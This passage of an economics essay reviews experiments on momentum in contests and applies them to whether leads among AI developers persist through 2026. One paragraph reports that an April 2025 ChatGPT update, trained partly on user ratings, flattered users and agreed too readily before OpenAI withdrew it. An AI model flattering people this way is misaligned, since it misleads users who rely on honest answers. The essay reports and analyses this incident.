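Judo fights for a bronze medal allow a test of psychological momentum on its own. One fighter may arrive after a win and the other after a loss, but both have the same prize at stake because no further fight follows. Cohen-Zada, Krumer and Shtudiner (2016), in *Psychological Momentum and Gender*, found that, after accounting for skill, men who had just won were more likely to win again, but women were not. They point to evidence that testosterone improves performance. The men's result is unlikely to be explained by recent winners being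 in better form than their past results suggest, because that should have shown up among women too.

In *Momentum-stopping*, Gómez Seeber (2024) studied interruptions in professional matches of the video game Counter-Strike, where teams of five usually need to win 16 rounds. A team can call a technical timeout when, for example, its connection is slow. Players and coaches may not talk during the break, so they cannot use it to plan. The break doesn't change the score, so it leaves any strategic momentum intact, but it may disrupt a team's confidence or concentration.

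The sample had 35,974 rounds and 562 technical timeouts. Timeouts made a clear difference only after one team had won at least three rounds in a row. A timeout then raised the winning team's chance of losing the next round by 13 percentage points if that team called it and by 11.7 points if the losing team did. The technical problem is unlikely to explain both results, because it should hurt whichever team has it. But only some of the 562 timeouts followed such a streak, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

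Winning also brings a material advantage in this game, because players who survive a round keep their weapons. Gómez Seeber accounted for equipment and money, so this advantage is less likely to be mistaken for psychological momentum. Gómez Seeber cites work by Meier and colleagues (2020) on scheduled breaks in tennis that also found psychological momentum.

### Buying effort in a best-of-three

Researchers can observe effort directly in the laboratory. In *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012) had 108 students each play 20 best-of-three contests, with a new opponent every time. Each round was a Tullock contest, and a student's effort was the amount of money they chose to spend. The winner of each best-of-three contest received 100 francs, an experimental currency.

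In the basic version, theory predicts that the winner of round one will spend three times as much as the loser in round two, so 75% of contests should end there. Only 61% did. If third rounds were even, the winner of round one won about 80% of contests, compared with the predicted 87.5% and the 75% expected from coin tosses.

Two other versions helped to identify the cause. In one, each round win also paid 25 francs. First-round winners outspent first-round losers in round two with and without this payment, by 28.5 francs to 23.5 in one case and by 37.0 to 28.1 in the other. In the second, round wins also paid 25 francs but luck mattered more, and Mago and colleagues chose the numbers so that both players had the same prize spread in round two. Winners and losers then spent almost the same, 24.4 and 23.3 francs, and 51% of contests ended in two rounds. If winning had boosted confidence enough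 to raise spending, the effect should have appeared here too.

The winner of round two also did not spend significantly more in round three, where the spreads are equal again. Mago and colleagues conclude that the momentum in their experiment was strategic.

However, first-round losers increased their spending in round two, when they were predicted to cut it sharply. First-round winners also increased theirs. In the basic version, each student spent an average of 60.8 francs per contest, compared with a predicted 32, so two opponents together spent more than the prize was worth.

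One possible reason is that people enjoy winning, which would work like the round prizes discussed earlier. If winning a round felt as good as receiving 30 francs, the model would predict that 61% of contests end in two rounds and that each student spends about 54 francs, both close to what happened. Mago and colleagues list other possible reasons, including mistakes, a wish to beat the opponent and a reluctance to waste money already spent.

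### All-pay rounds and the tug-of-war

The prediction that losers give up immediately is much stronger when rounds are all-pay auctions, but it fails there too. In *Group Size Effect in Sequential Multi-battle Contests*, Zou and Cai had 120 people compete in groups of three or six, with a prize of 1,000 tokens for the first person in each group to win two rounds. In theory, after the first round, every loser bids nothing and the leader wins with a bid of 1.

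In groups of three, round-one losers bid an average of 254 tokens in round two, and leaders bid 344. Only 46% of these contests ended in two rounds, although in theory all of them should have. Round one should in theory be the most competitive, but players in groups of three bid 230 tokens in that round instead of the predicted 334. Players in groups of six bid somewhat more than predicted in round one.

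Zou and Cai also cite two-player experiments in which the winner of round one won the contest only 75% to 80% of the time, even when the rounds were all-pay auctions.

In Deck and Sheremeta's *Tug-of-War in the Laboratory* (2015), subjects similarly spent less than predicted in the first battle and more in later ones. If people expect the loser of the first battle to fight on, winning it is worth less than in the all-pay theory, so it makes sense to save some resources for later battles.

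### What a win tells the players

When effort is a sum of money, winning gives no information about ability, so Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) used a real task in *How success breeds success*. They had 438 students in Australia type strings of 20 characters backwards. They paired students who had performed about equally well beforehand, and each pair played a best-of-three contest for $20, with rounds of up to ten minutes. Each second of work cost a player half a cent, and players could stop at any time.

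A computer drew the winner of each round, and each player's chance of winning was their share of the strings completed. Two players with a 55% chance of winning could therefore get different results by luck alone. Descamps and colleagues compared winners and losers whose chances had been nearly identical, which removes the problem that winners may be better players.

The experiment had four versions, three of which replaced a round with the throw of a die. When a die decided round one, the prize spreads in round two were still unequal, but nobody had earned their lead. When a die decided round three, players no longer had to exert effort in a deciding round, which removed the reason for strategic momentum. In the fourth version, a die again decided round three, but players also saw both players' round-one performance and chances of winning, so they learned nothing new from the round-one result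 itself.

| Version | Effect of a first win on the chance of winning round two, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Effect on players' own estimate of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best-of-three | +20 | 9 to 30 | +21 |
| Die decides round one | +5 | −2 to 11 | +12 |
| Die decides round three | +8 | 3 to 13 | +16 |
| Die decides round three, and players see full round-one results | +4 | −4 to 12 | +10 |

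Descamps and colleagues conclude that a win helps because players take it as a sign that they are stronger than their opponent. This can be rational, since someone who learns they are stronger may have good reason to work harder. Much of what researchers have called psychological momentum could therefore be a sensible response to information.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that momentum exists. The last two versions differ only in what players learned about round one, but their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Winning by a die roll also raised players' confidence by 12 points without clearly improving their performance, so confidence alone does not seem to be enough to improve it.

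The evidence against strategic momentum is stronger, at least for this task. If the players cared only about money, a full third round would cost each of them $3, so a tie would be worth $7. The round-one winner would then have $13 at stake in round two, and the round-one loser $7. Under the Tullock formula, the winner should work for almost ten minutes and the loser for just over five. When a die decided round one, the actual difference was about half a minute. Players who were better at reasoning backwards in separate puzzles showed no more strategic momentum than the others, although this comparison included only 58 people.

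Students who had come to the laboratory to do a task may not have minded doing it for another ten minutes. If so, a third round was less of a burden than the money suggests, and they had little reason to show strategic momentum. Mago and colleagues' subjects paid for every unit of effort and had nothing to learn about each other's ability. These differences could explain why the two experiments point to different causes.

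### Revenge and intimidation

Some people try harder after losing, while others give up. In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) tested their own advice to spend the whole budget on one final prize, based on total performance across both rounds. The 96 subjects in Zurich chose an effort between 0 and 55 in each round, and a random number then raised or lowered their performance. Theory predicted 41% more effort with one final prize than with a separate, equal prize in each round, but the actual increase was 10%.

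Part of the shortfall came from losers who worked harder than expected when there were separate prizes. The first result did not affect the second prize, so winners and losers should both have chosen an effort of about 23 in round two. Among subjects with average effort in round one, those who had won chose about 28 and those who had lost chose about 34. Klein and Schmutzler call this a revenge effect, and it was much stronger among women.

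With a single final prize, the pattern reversed. Theory again predicts equal effort from both sides, but laggards chose less effort in round two than leaders who had worked equally hard in round one. Klein and Schmutzler call this an intimidation effect. Laggards were sharply split, however, with 24% choosing zero in round two and 23% choosing the maximum.

Laggards gave up much more often when they were far behind. In the half of cases where they were furthest behind, about 40% gave up and slightly under 20% went all out. In the other half, fewer than 10% gave up and about 30% went all out. Both leaders and laggards reduced their effort as the gap grew, but by less than the theory of discouragement predicts. The cap of 55 may exaggerate the intimidation effect, because more laggards than leaders hit it and might have gone higher.

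### Leaders who do not ease off

In an all-pay auction with a head start, theory predicts that the leader reduces their bid far more than the player who is behind. Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, tested this with 180 students in Abu Dhabi. Two players bid in two stages for a prize of 20 dirhams. The higher total won, so the player who bid more in the first stage had a head start in the second. Both players paid all their bids.

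Before the second stage, players learned the opponent's exact bid, who was ahead, whether the opponent had bid at least 5 dirhams, or whether the opponent had bid at least 10. In theory, total bids should equal the value of the prize on average, whatever the feedback. In the experiment, total bids exceeded the value of the prize by 7% to 9%, with no significant difference between the four kinds of feedback.

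Suppose players see the exact bids, and one has bid half the value of the prize while the other has bid nothing. In theory, each should then drop out half the time. The regression estimates of Goel and colleagues imply that laggards drop out about 48% of the time, but leaders only about 15%. Laggards' second bid averages about 39% of the prize, close to the predicted 37.5%. Leaders' second bid averages about 40%, far above the predicted 12.5%. These estimates are rough, but they resemble the results of the Munich experiment described earlier, in which the favored players hardly cut back.

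Money already spent also kept people in the contest, although in theory it should make no difference. For every tenth of the prize that both players had already spent, laggards were about 7 percentage points less likely to drop out.

The same inference problem arises here because players chose their own first bids. Players who bid a lot in the first stage may always bid a lot. That would make leaders seem reluctant to ease off and make past spending seem to matter. Goel and colleagues suggest that future experiments assign head starts and past spending at random.

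### From minutes to years

These experiments support the prediction that people try less hard as a contest becomes more uneven, but contradict the prediction that one early loss makes an equally matched rival give up. Firms may be quicker to quit than students, because a firm that leaves a race can use its money and staff elsewhere, while a student who stops bidding has nothing else to do until the next contest. The pleasure of winning can also keep a student bidding, even if it is worth only a few francs, but it would hardly justify years of losses to a firm's investors.

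Psychological momentum is the least likely to carry over to firms. If a technical timeout in a video game can interrupt it, it probably does not link a firm's success this year to its success three years later. Information lasts longer. A product launch or a failed project can change what a firm and its investors believe about its chances, and rival firms usually know less about each other than students matched by ability in an experiment do.

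Zou and Cai describe an experiment closer to an innovation race, in which Zizzo in 2002 had pairs of subjects compete to be the first to win ten rounds. Leaders did not spend significantly more than followers, and followers did not necessarily drop out as the gap grew. Mago and colleagues point out that these subjects had limited budgets, so they also had to decide how to spread their money over the rounds. The budgets could matter because, in Klumpp's model, strategic momentum disappears when rivals have fixed budgets and no other use for the money.

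Most of these experiments also leave out the advantages that a win can bring. Winning a round didn't help subjects type faster or reduce what they paid for effort in the next one. A firm that wins customers or investment may get more from each unit of effort afterwards, so its lead could be harder to reverse than a lead in the laboratory, even if its rival is just as determined.

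## Do leads in compute, data and revenue carry over in AI development?

The companies that build the most capable AI models now release new ones every few months. If each generation is a round, the developer with the best model could start the next round with a win advantage. The model may bring in revenue to fund its successor, help the developer secure computing power, produce training data, or do part of the research. But these gains give the developer a head start only to the extent that rivals cannot get them too.

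At the end of 2026, the leading AI developers are three American companies: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini).

### Revenue and capital

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research organization Epoch AI, describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, revenue pays for more computing power, and computing power produces better AI. Anthropic, for example, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $9.7 billion, equal to about 60% of its revenue, on computing for research and development, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

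OpenAI did not stay ahead, so this loop does not reliably favor whoever is ahead. The table shows annualized revenue, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. The figures come from You and Bye, and the first two for OpenAI are You and Bye's combined total minus Anthropic's share.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $5.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Start of 2026 | about $21 billion | $9 billion |
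| Summer 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |

In about 19 months, OpenAI went from earning more than five times as much as Anthropic to earning less. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. You and Bye suggest that the surge in 2026 came from AI coding agents, which became good enough for many more uses around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

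Anthropic's new lead soon looked less secure. Its revenue rose by about 150% between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Willison (2026), citing figures from the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35% between the start of July and late August, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6. But *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

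Revenue can move this quickly because customers are free to leave. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or quit with little or no notice.

The gap between the two companies is also hard to measure because they count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. *Axios* reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI used Anthropic's method, and that the figure was $20 billion lower by OpenAI's own method. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year. By Anthropic's method, the two companies may have been almost level in September, although a quarterly average understates a growing company's revenue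 at the end of the quarter.

A lead can also bring in money before customers pay, because investors will pay now for a share of later profits. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026. In November it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised about $81 billion, which the Associated Press called the largest such offering on record.

This capital cannot explain how Anthropic caught up, because Anthropic has hardly spent any of it. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion before its public offering and still had $131 billion. Any benefit to its models will come in later generations.

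Investors also fund companies that are behind. *The Next Web* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its costs were about $21 billion. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 11% implies costs of about $15 billion. OpenAI therefore spent more than Anthropic despite having less revenue, though the two may adjust their accounts differently. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits without first winning AI customers.

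The loop does separate these companies from smaller ones. You and Bye estimate that every other company devoted to developing models, including the Chinese ones, had annualized revenue below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Sales of that size can't cover $9.7 billion of research computing in six months.

### Compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. More compute allows larger training runs, but developers use much of it to try out ideas. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which $5 billion went to research and development, mostly for experiments rather than the final training of released models.

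A lead in compute should last longer than one in revenue, because developers reserve capacity years ahead and chips sold to one company are unavailable to others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes these contracts in unusual detail. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven deals worth a total of $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, about $441 billion, even if it never uses the capacity. Other estimates of the total are higher, with Kahn putting it at up to $750 billion and Mowshowitz at about $800 billion.

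OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's compute, measured in electrical power, had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. She wrote that annualized revenue had grown over the same years from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. Friar presents this as evidence that compute produces revenue, but the figures would look the same if OpenAI had bought more compute as demand rose.

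Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite OpenAI's early advantage in compute. One reason may be that developers can rent compute. Anthropic runs its models mainly in other companies' data centers, and its suppliers include Google and SpaceXAI, which make competing models. A developer with spare capacity can earn more by renting it to a rival than by using it on a weaker model of its own. Such rentals move compute toward whichever developer has the most customers at the time, but they also leave Anthropic dependent on companies that could later keep their chips for themselves.

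Long contracts can also turn a lead into a burden. Kahn reports that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, while its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June 2026. The cash it held before the public offering, plus the $81 billion it raised, would cover a quarter to a third of its commitments. The rest must come from future sales or new investors.

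The return on compute has also changed quickly. Tully reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A price war could lower the return again while its payments for compute stayed the same.

### Usage data

Whether a lead in data lasts depends on how long additional data keeps improving the product, as in Hagiu and Wright's model. There is good evidence that usage data can improve an AI product, but little evidence that it keeps rivals from catching up.

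The clearest example comes from Cursor, a code editor that predicts what a programmer will type next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes training this feature on whether users accepted its suggestions. The feature handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor could release a new version and collect data on it within about two hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor compared the model only with its own predecessor, so the result does not show how much worse a rival with a tenth of the data would have done.

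Code completion also suits this method unusually well, because a programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion within seconds. Users' reactions to a conversation are less reliable. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model behind ChatGPT that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the ratings had probably weakened the training signal that kept this behavior in check.

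The customers who bring in the most revenue don't necessarily supply the most data. When Anthropic began asking consumers in August 2025 whether it could train on their conversations, it excluded business customers from the change. Businesses provide most of its revenue, so Anthropic may get less training data per dollar of sales than OpenAI does.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, far more than Claude, yet Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in the following year. This is rough evidence that general usage data don't give a decisive advantage. Data could still matter within a single kind of work. Anthropic was strong in coding early on, and what it learned from programmers may have helped it stay strong. But better coding models also attract more programmers, so Anthropic's continued strength in coding doesn't by itself show that data improved its models.

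### AI-assisted research

AI research is the most likely way for a head start to grow, because a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. The most detailed outside evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data.

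METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed perhaps 80% of it to AI.

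Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how much these figures depend on METR's choices. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

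Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress and training compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays the same, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as the easier ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

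By the same reasoning, a rival with weaker AI might keep up by using more compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, four times as much compute has the same effect as four times as much labor. A developer such as Google, which designs its own chips, could offset some of Anthropic's advantage this way.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks the share of research that AI carries out, not how fast the research goes. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records, sorted them into categories, and had Claude rate how far AI had taken over each kind of work. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it entirely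 on its own. Claude was rating its own contribution, which is a reason for caution, but the increase is large enough that some of it is probably real.

None of this shows that Anthropic is gaining on its rivals, because METR studied only one company. OpenAI appears to be speeding up too. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every workday of their own. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on AI agents, and those in the top tenth used over $7,000. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress will probably not keep pace with these numbers, because research has other bottlenecks.

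OpenAI counts workdays and Anthropic counts the share of work that AI leads, so we can't tell from these figures which company has gained more. How long a lead lasts depends heavily on the difference in their gains. Suppose a rival starts six months behind a leader that now moves at twice the old pace. The table shows their positions a year later, where one month of progress is what either company used to achieve in a month.

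| Rival's pace, relative to the old one | Gap, in months of progress | How long ago the leader was where the rival is now | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 1.5 | 12 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 months |

Published estimates of how far one developer trails another usually give the lag in months, as in the third column. In the middle row, the lag is still six months even though the capability gap has doubled. In the bottom row, the lag has halved even though the rival has not narrowed the capability gap. A lag in months can therefore be misleading when the pace of research is changing.

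### What rivals can copy

A developer's discoveries often spread whether or not it publishes them. OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, and published a description of its training method. Seeing that something works can save a follower much of the effort of finding out, even if the leader never explains how it did it.

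Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct way to copy. In DeepSeek's paper on R1, distillation worked far better on a small model than repeating R1's training did. DeepSeek trained an open model with 32 billion parameters by trial and error, much as it had trained R1, and the model solved 47% of the problems on a 2024 American high-school mathematics exam. The same open model, trained instead on examples that R1 had produced, solved 72.6%, still short of R1's own 79.8%.

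Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. It also said that when it released a new model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has an interest in portraying its rivals as imitators, and these numbers do not show how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models. But they suggest that followers can begin using a leader's new model to train their own almost immediately after its release.

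Staff who change employers also carry knowledge between developers, which can help either a leader or a follower. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic was then the smaller company, so these moves helped a follower. If people now join Anthropic because it is ahead, their moves will reinforce its lead.

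Developers who come later need less compute to match earlier models. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower two years behind would need only an eighth of the compute the leader had used to match the leader's last model. Matching the next one would still take a lot of compute, because the leader can use the same improvements to go further with the compute it has.

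Companies can turn these savings into products by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that cannot train a leading model can adapt one of these, and its customers need not pay a leader's prices. Willison cites *Financial Times* reporting that Anthropic's best model struggled to attract users in the summer of 2026 while cheaper tools did well. A lead in quality is worth less to a developer if most customers are satisfied with something slightly worse.

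Leaders can close some of these leaks. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Leaders can also delay releasing a model so that only their own company benefits from it. Once a model is on sale, rivals' engineers may use it to write code, and outsiders can try to distill it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public releases alone could be read as a sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

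### Who has been in first place?

No AI developer has held first place for long, although one should have if winning one round made a developer much stronger in the next. Epoch AI lists the models that set a new record on its capabilities index between May 2024 and February 2025, excluding those trained to reason at length. The seven releases came, in order, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Anthropic, Google, Google and OpenAI.

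The record therefore passed to a different company in five of six cases. If the three companies had been equally likely to set each new record, this would have happened in four of six cases on average. Six cases are too few to show that holding the record was a disadvantage, but they show no sign of momentum. Release schedules explain some of the alternation, since a company that has just released its best model usually needs several months to prepare another.

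The top-ranked model has kept changing since then. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines several benchmarks into one index. It ranked Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, first in July 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 first in August and Google's Gemini 3 Pro first in November. On October 28, 2026, it ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, though only selected users could use that model. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon three weeks later, Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It also found that Neon did about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task.

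These rankings are a limited test of whether leads persist. They show the order of developers but little about the size of a lead, so a developer that is barely ahead counts the same as one that is far ahead. They also cover only models that outsiders can test. A company could fall to third place in public while it had the strongest model in private, and it would use the private model for its research.

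OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have taken turns in first place on these lists, apart from a brief period when xAI led. A company seems to stay in this group much longer than it stays first.

### How far behind are the others?

In *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, using its capabilities index, it put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates use different methods, which may explain some of the apparent narrowing. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model at the frontier of its index in that period was American.

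The followers had kept pace with an improving leader for about three years, and had perhaps narrowed the gap, but had not passed it. This is roughly what one would expect if copying were easier than leading. Distillation and cheaper training help a follower get close to the leader's latest model but do little to help it go further.

All three estimates predate most of the acceleration that METR measured. If the American frontier now moves twice as fast, a seven-month lag represents as much progress as a fourteen-month lag did before. Chinese developers may have sped up too, but they have less money to do so, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's figures cover them.

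Leads within the leading group have not lasted. OpenAI lost a fivefold advantage in revenue in less than two years, and first place on the indexes has changed hands repeatedly. The gap between that group and everyone else has widened in revenue and probably in compute, but the lag in months had held steady or shrunk by the start of 2026. AI-assisted research is the most likely development to change either pattern. Its effects at Anthropic became large only after October 2025, and a developer can keep the models that produce them to itself, which it could not do with a product its customers had to use.

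## How do such leads change how hard AI developers compete?

If AI developers compete for the revenue from each generation of models, one that falls behind can still compete for revenue from the next. But it may have nothing left to gain if the competition is for a single decisive system, such as one that could take over AI research entirely. The effect of a lead also depends on how large an advantage a win gives relative to the prize, how fast that advantage fades, and whether a new method can eliminate it.

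### The same lead under different prizes

Suppose two equal developers compete over three generations of models. Each generation is a round, run as an all-pay auction, and each win brings a head start of 0.2 in later rounds. The table shows average efforts when the same developer wins every round, and the prizes in each column add up to 3. Clark and colleagues solved the contests in the first two columns, and the last column is the all-pay best-of-three from earlier.

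| | A prize of 1 in every round | A prize of 3 for winning the last round | A prize of 3 for winning two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one, each developer | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| Round two, leader | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Round two, laggard | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Round three, leader | 0.18 | 1.13 | not played |
| Round three, laggard | 0.42 | 1.47 | not played |

In round two, the leader is one win ahead in every column. If each round has its own prize, the laggard spends slightly more than the leader. If the only prize comes at the end, the laggard spends nothing. Winning the round would only tie the contest, and tied rivals spend as much as they expect to gain, so a tie is worth nothing to the laggard.

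The contest to build a decisive system could fit either of the last two columns. If the prize goes to whoever has the best model at a critical moment, the laggard returns for the last round and outspends the leader, because a head start of 0.4 is small next to a prize of 3. If every earlier win is a step toward the finish, the laggard never returns.

AI developers already earn revenue from each generation, which fits the first column. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a first mover dominant. Developers may still act as if there were a final prize, because their effort depends on what they expect to win.

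### Size, decay and resets

A trailing developer gives up once the leader's head start from past wins is worth at least as much as the prize, so the size of the market matters as much as the size of the lead. A $5 billion head start would keep the trailing developer out of a $4 billion market but not a $50 billion one. Developers that had given up can return if the market grows.

A lead that fades quickly doesn't discourage anyone for long. In the earlier eight-round example, each win brought a permanent head start of 0.05, and the loser of round one spent much less than the leader in round two. If the head start lasts only one round, the leader has no long-term advantage to defend, so both rivals have the same amount at stake. The laggard spends 0.52 and the leader 0.48, and they spend similar amounts in every round until the last. But together they spend only 1.05 in round one, compared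 with 2.4 when the head start is permanent, because there is less to gain from getting ahead.

A new method that makes the leader's accumulated advantage worthless can have the same effect as fast decay. Both sides then have a reason to keep competing however far apart they are, as in the tug-of-war with random resets.

| If this describes AI development | Expected pattern of effort |
|---|---|
| One final prize, with every win counting toward it | The laggard gives up |
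| A prize in each round, small lasting head starts and a known last round | The laggard works harder than the leader late in the series |
| Lasting leads, with luck in every round | Total effort peaks when the rivals are level |
| Leads that fade quickly, or new methods that erase them | Both sides fight on indefinitely |

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Large companies that fell behind did not give up. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, most of which now goes to data centers and chips. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and they planned to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. Google, one of the three leading AI developers, raised its spending by 114%. Meta, which is not in that group, raised its spending by 80% and lifted the low end of its 2026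 plan from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October.

OpenAI kept spending more than Anthropic after Anthropic overtook it in revenue. It also reacted quickly when it lost first place on benchmarks. In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and delayed other projects to focus on ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 later that month.

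Smaller companies behaved differently. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, and Inflection then turned to business software. Character.AI moved away from training its own large models the same year. Both still had a product to sell, but neither could match the leaders' spending. This fits the prediction that a laggard gives up when the head start is larger than the prize it could win.

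Other companies entered the following year. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 before it had released a product. Microsoft released a large language model of its own in August 2025, although it already had access to OpenAI's. These companies could have entered because the market had grown, even if the leaders' advantage had not shrunk.

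Some companies have started competing less hard without quitting. SpaceXAI rents computing power to Anthropic while still training its own models. A developer that expected to win the next round would probably need that capacity itself, though SpaceXAI may have had more than it could use.

Governments are also spending on AI computing, whether their developers lead or trail. The Georgetown research center CSET (2025) describes a US plan for nine supercomputers, one with 100,000 Nvidia processors, at three national laboratories. The European Union, which has no developer in the leading group, announced in February 2025 that it would raise €20 billion for large AI computing centers.

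The last of the four patterns in the table best fits companies that can afford to keep competing. They continued to invest after losing a lead, as one would expect if leads fade or new methods can erase them. It is too early to say whether companies that are behind work harder in late rounds, because nobody knows which round will be the final one.

### Why spending cannot settle the question

Average total effort is 3 in all three versions of the worked example, so total spending alone cannot show which contest the developers think they are in. The timing of spending is more informative, but the prize has also been growing. In an even Tullock contest, each rival spends a quarter of the prize, so if the prize grows by 84%, spending does too, without any change in who is ahead. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in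 both companies' cloud businesses.

Data centers also serve more than one purpose. Amazon more than doubled its capital spending in a year, but much of the new capacity is for customers, including Anthropic. A cloud company can profit from the race whichever developer wins.

The models also assume that rivals choose their effort after seeing the last result, but data-center spending follows plans made years earlier. Fitzgerald reports that Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, so its spending would stay high for some time even if it fell behind.

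The pace of releases is a similarly flawed measure of effort. AI that speeds up research lets a developer release more models without trying harder, so the three-week gap between Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon may not reflect greater effort.

A better test would compare the research budgets of two similarly strong developers after one had narrowly beaten the other, as Gauriot and Page did with tennis balls that landed close to a line. There are too few leading developers and rounds to do this well.

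### From one round to a changing lead

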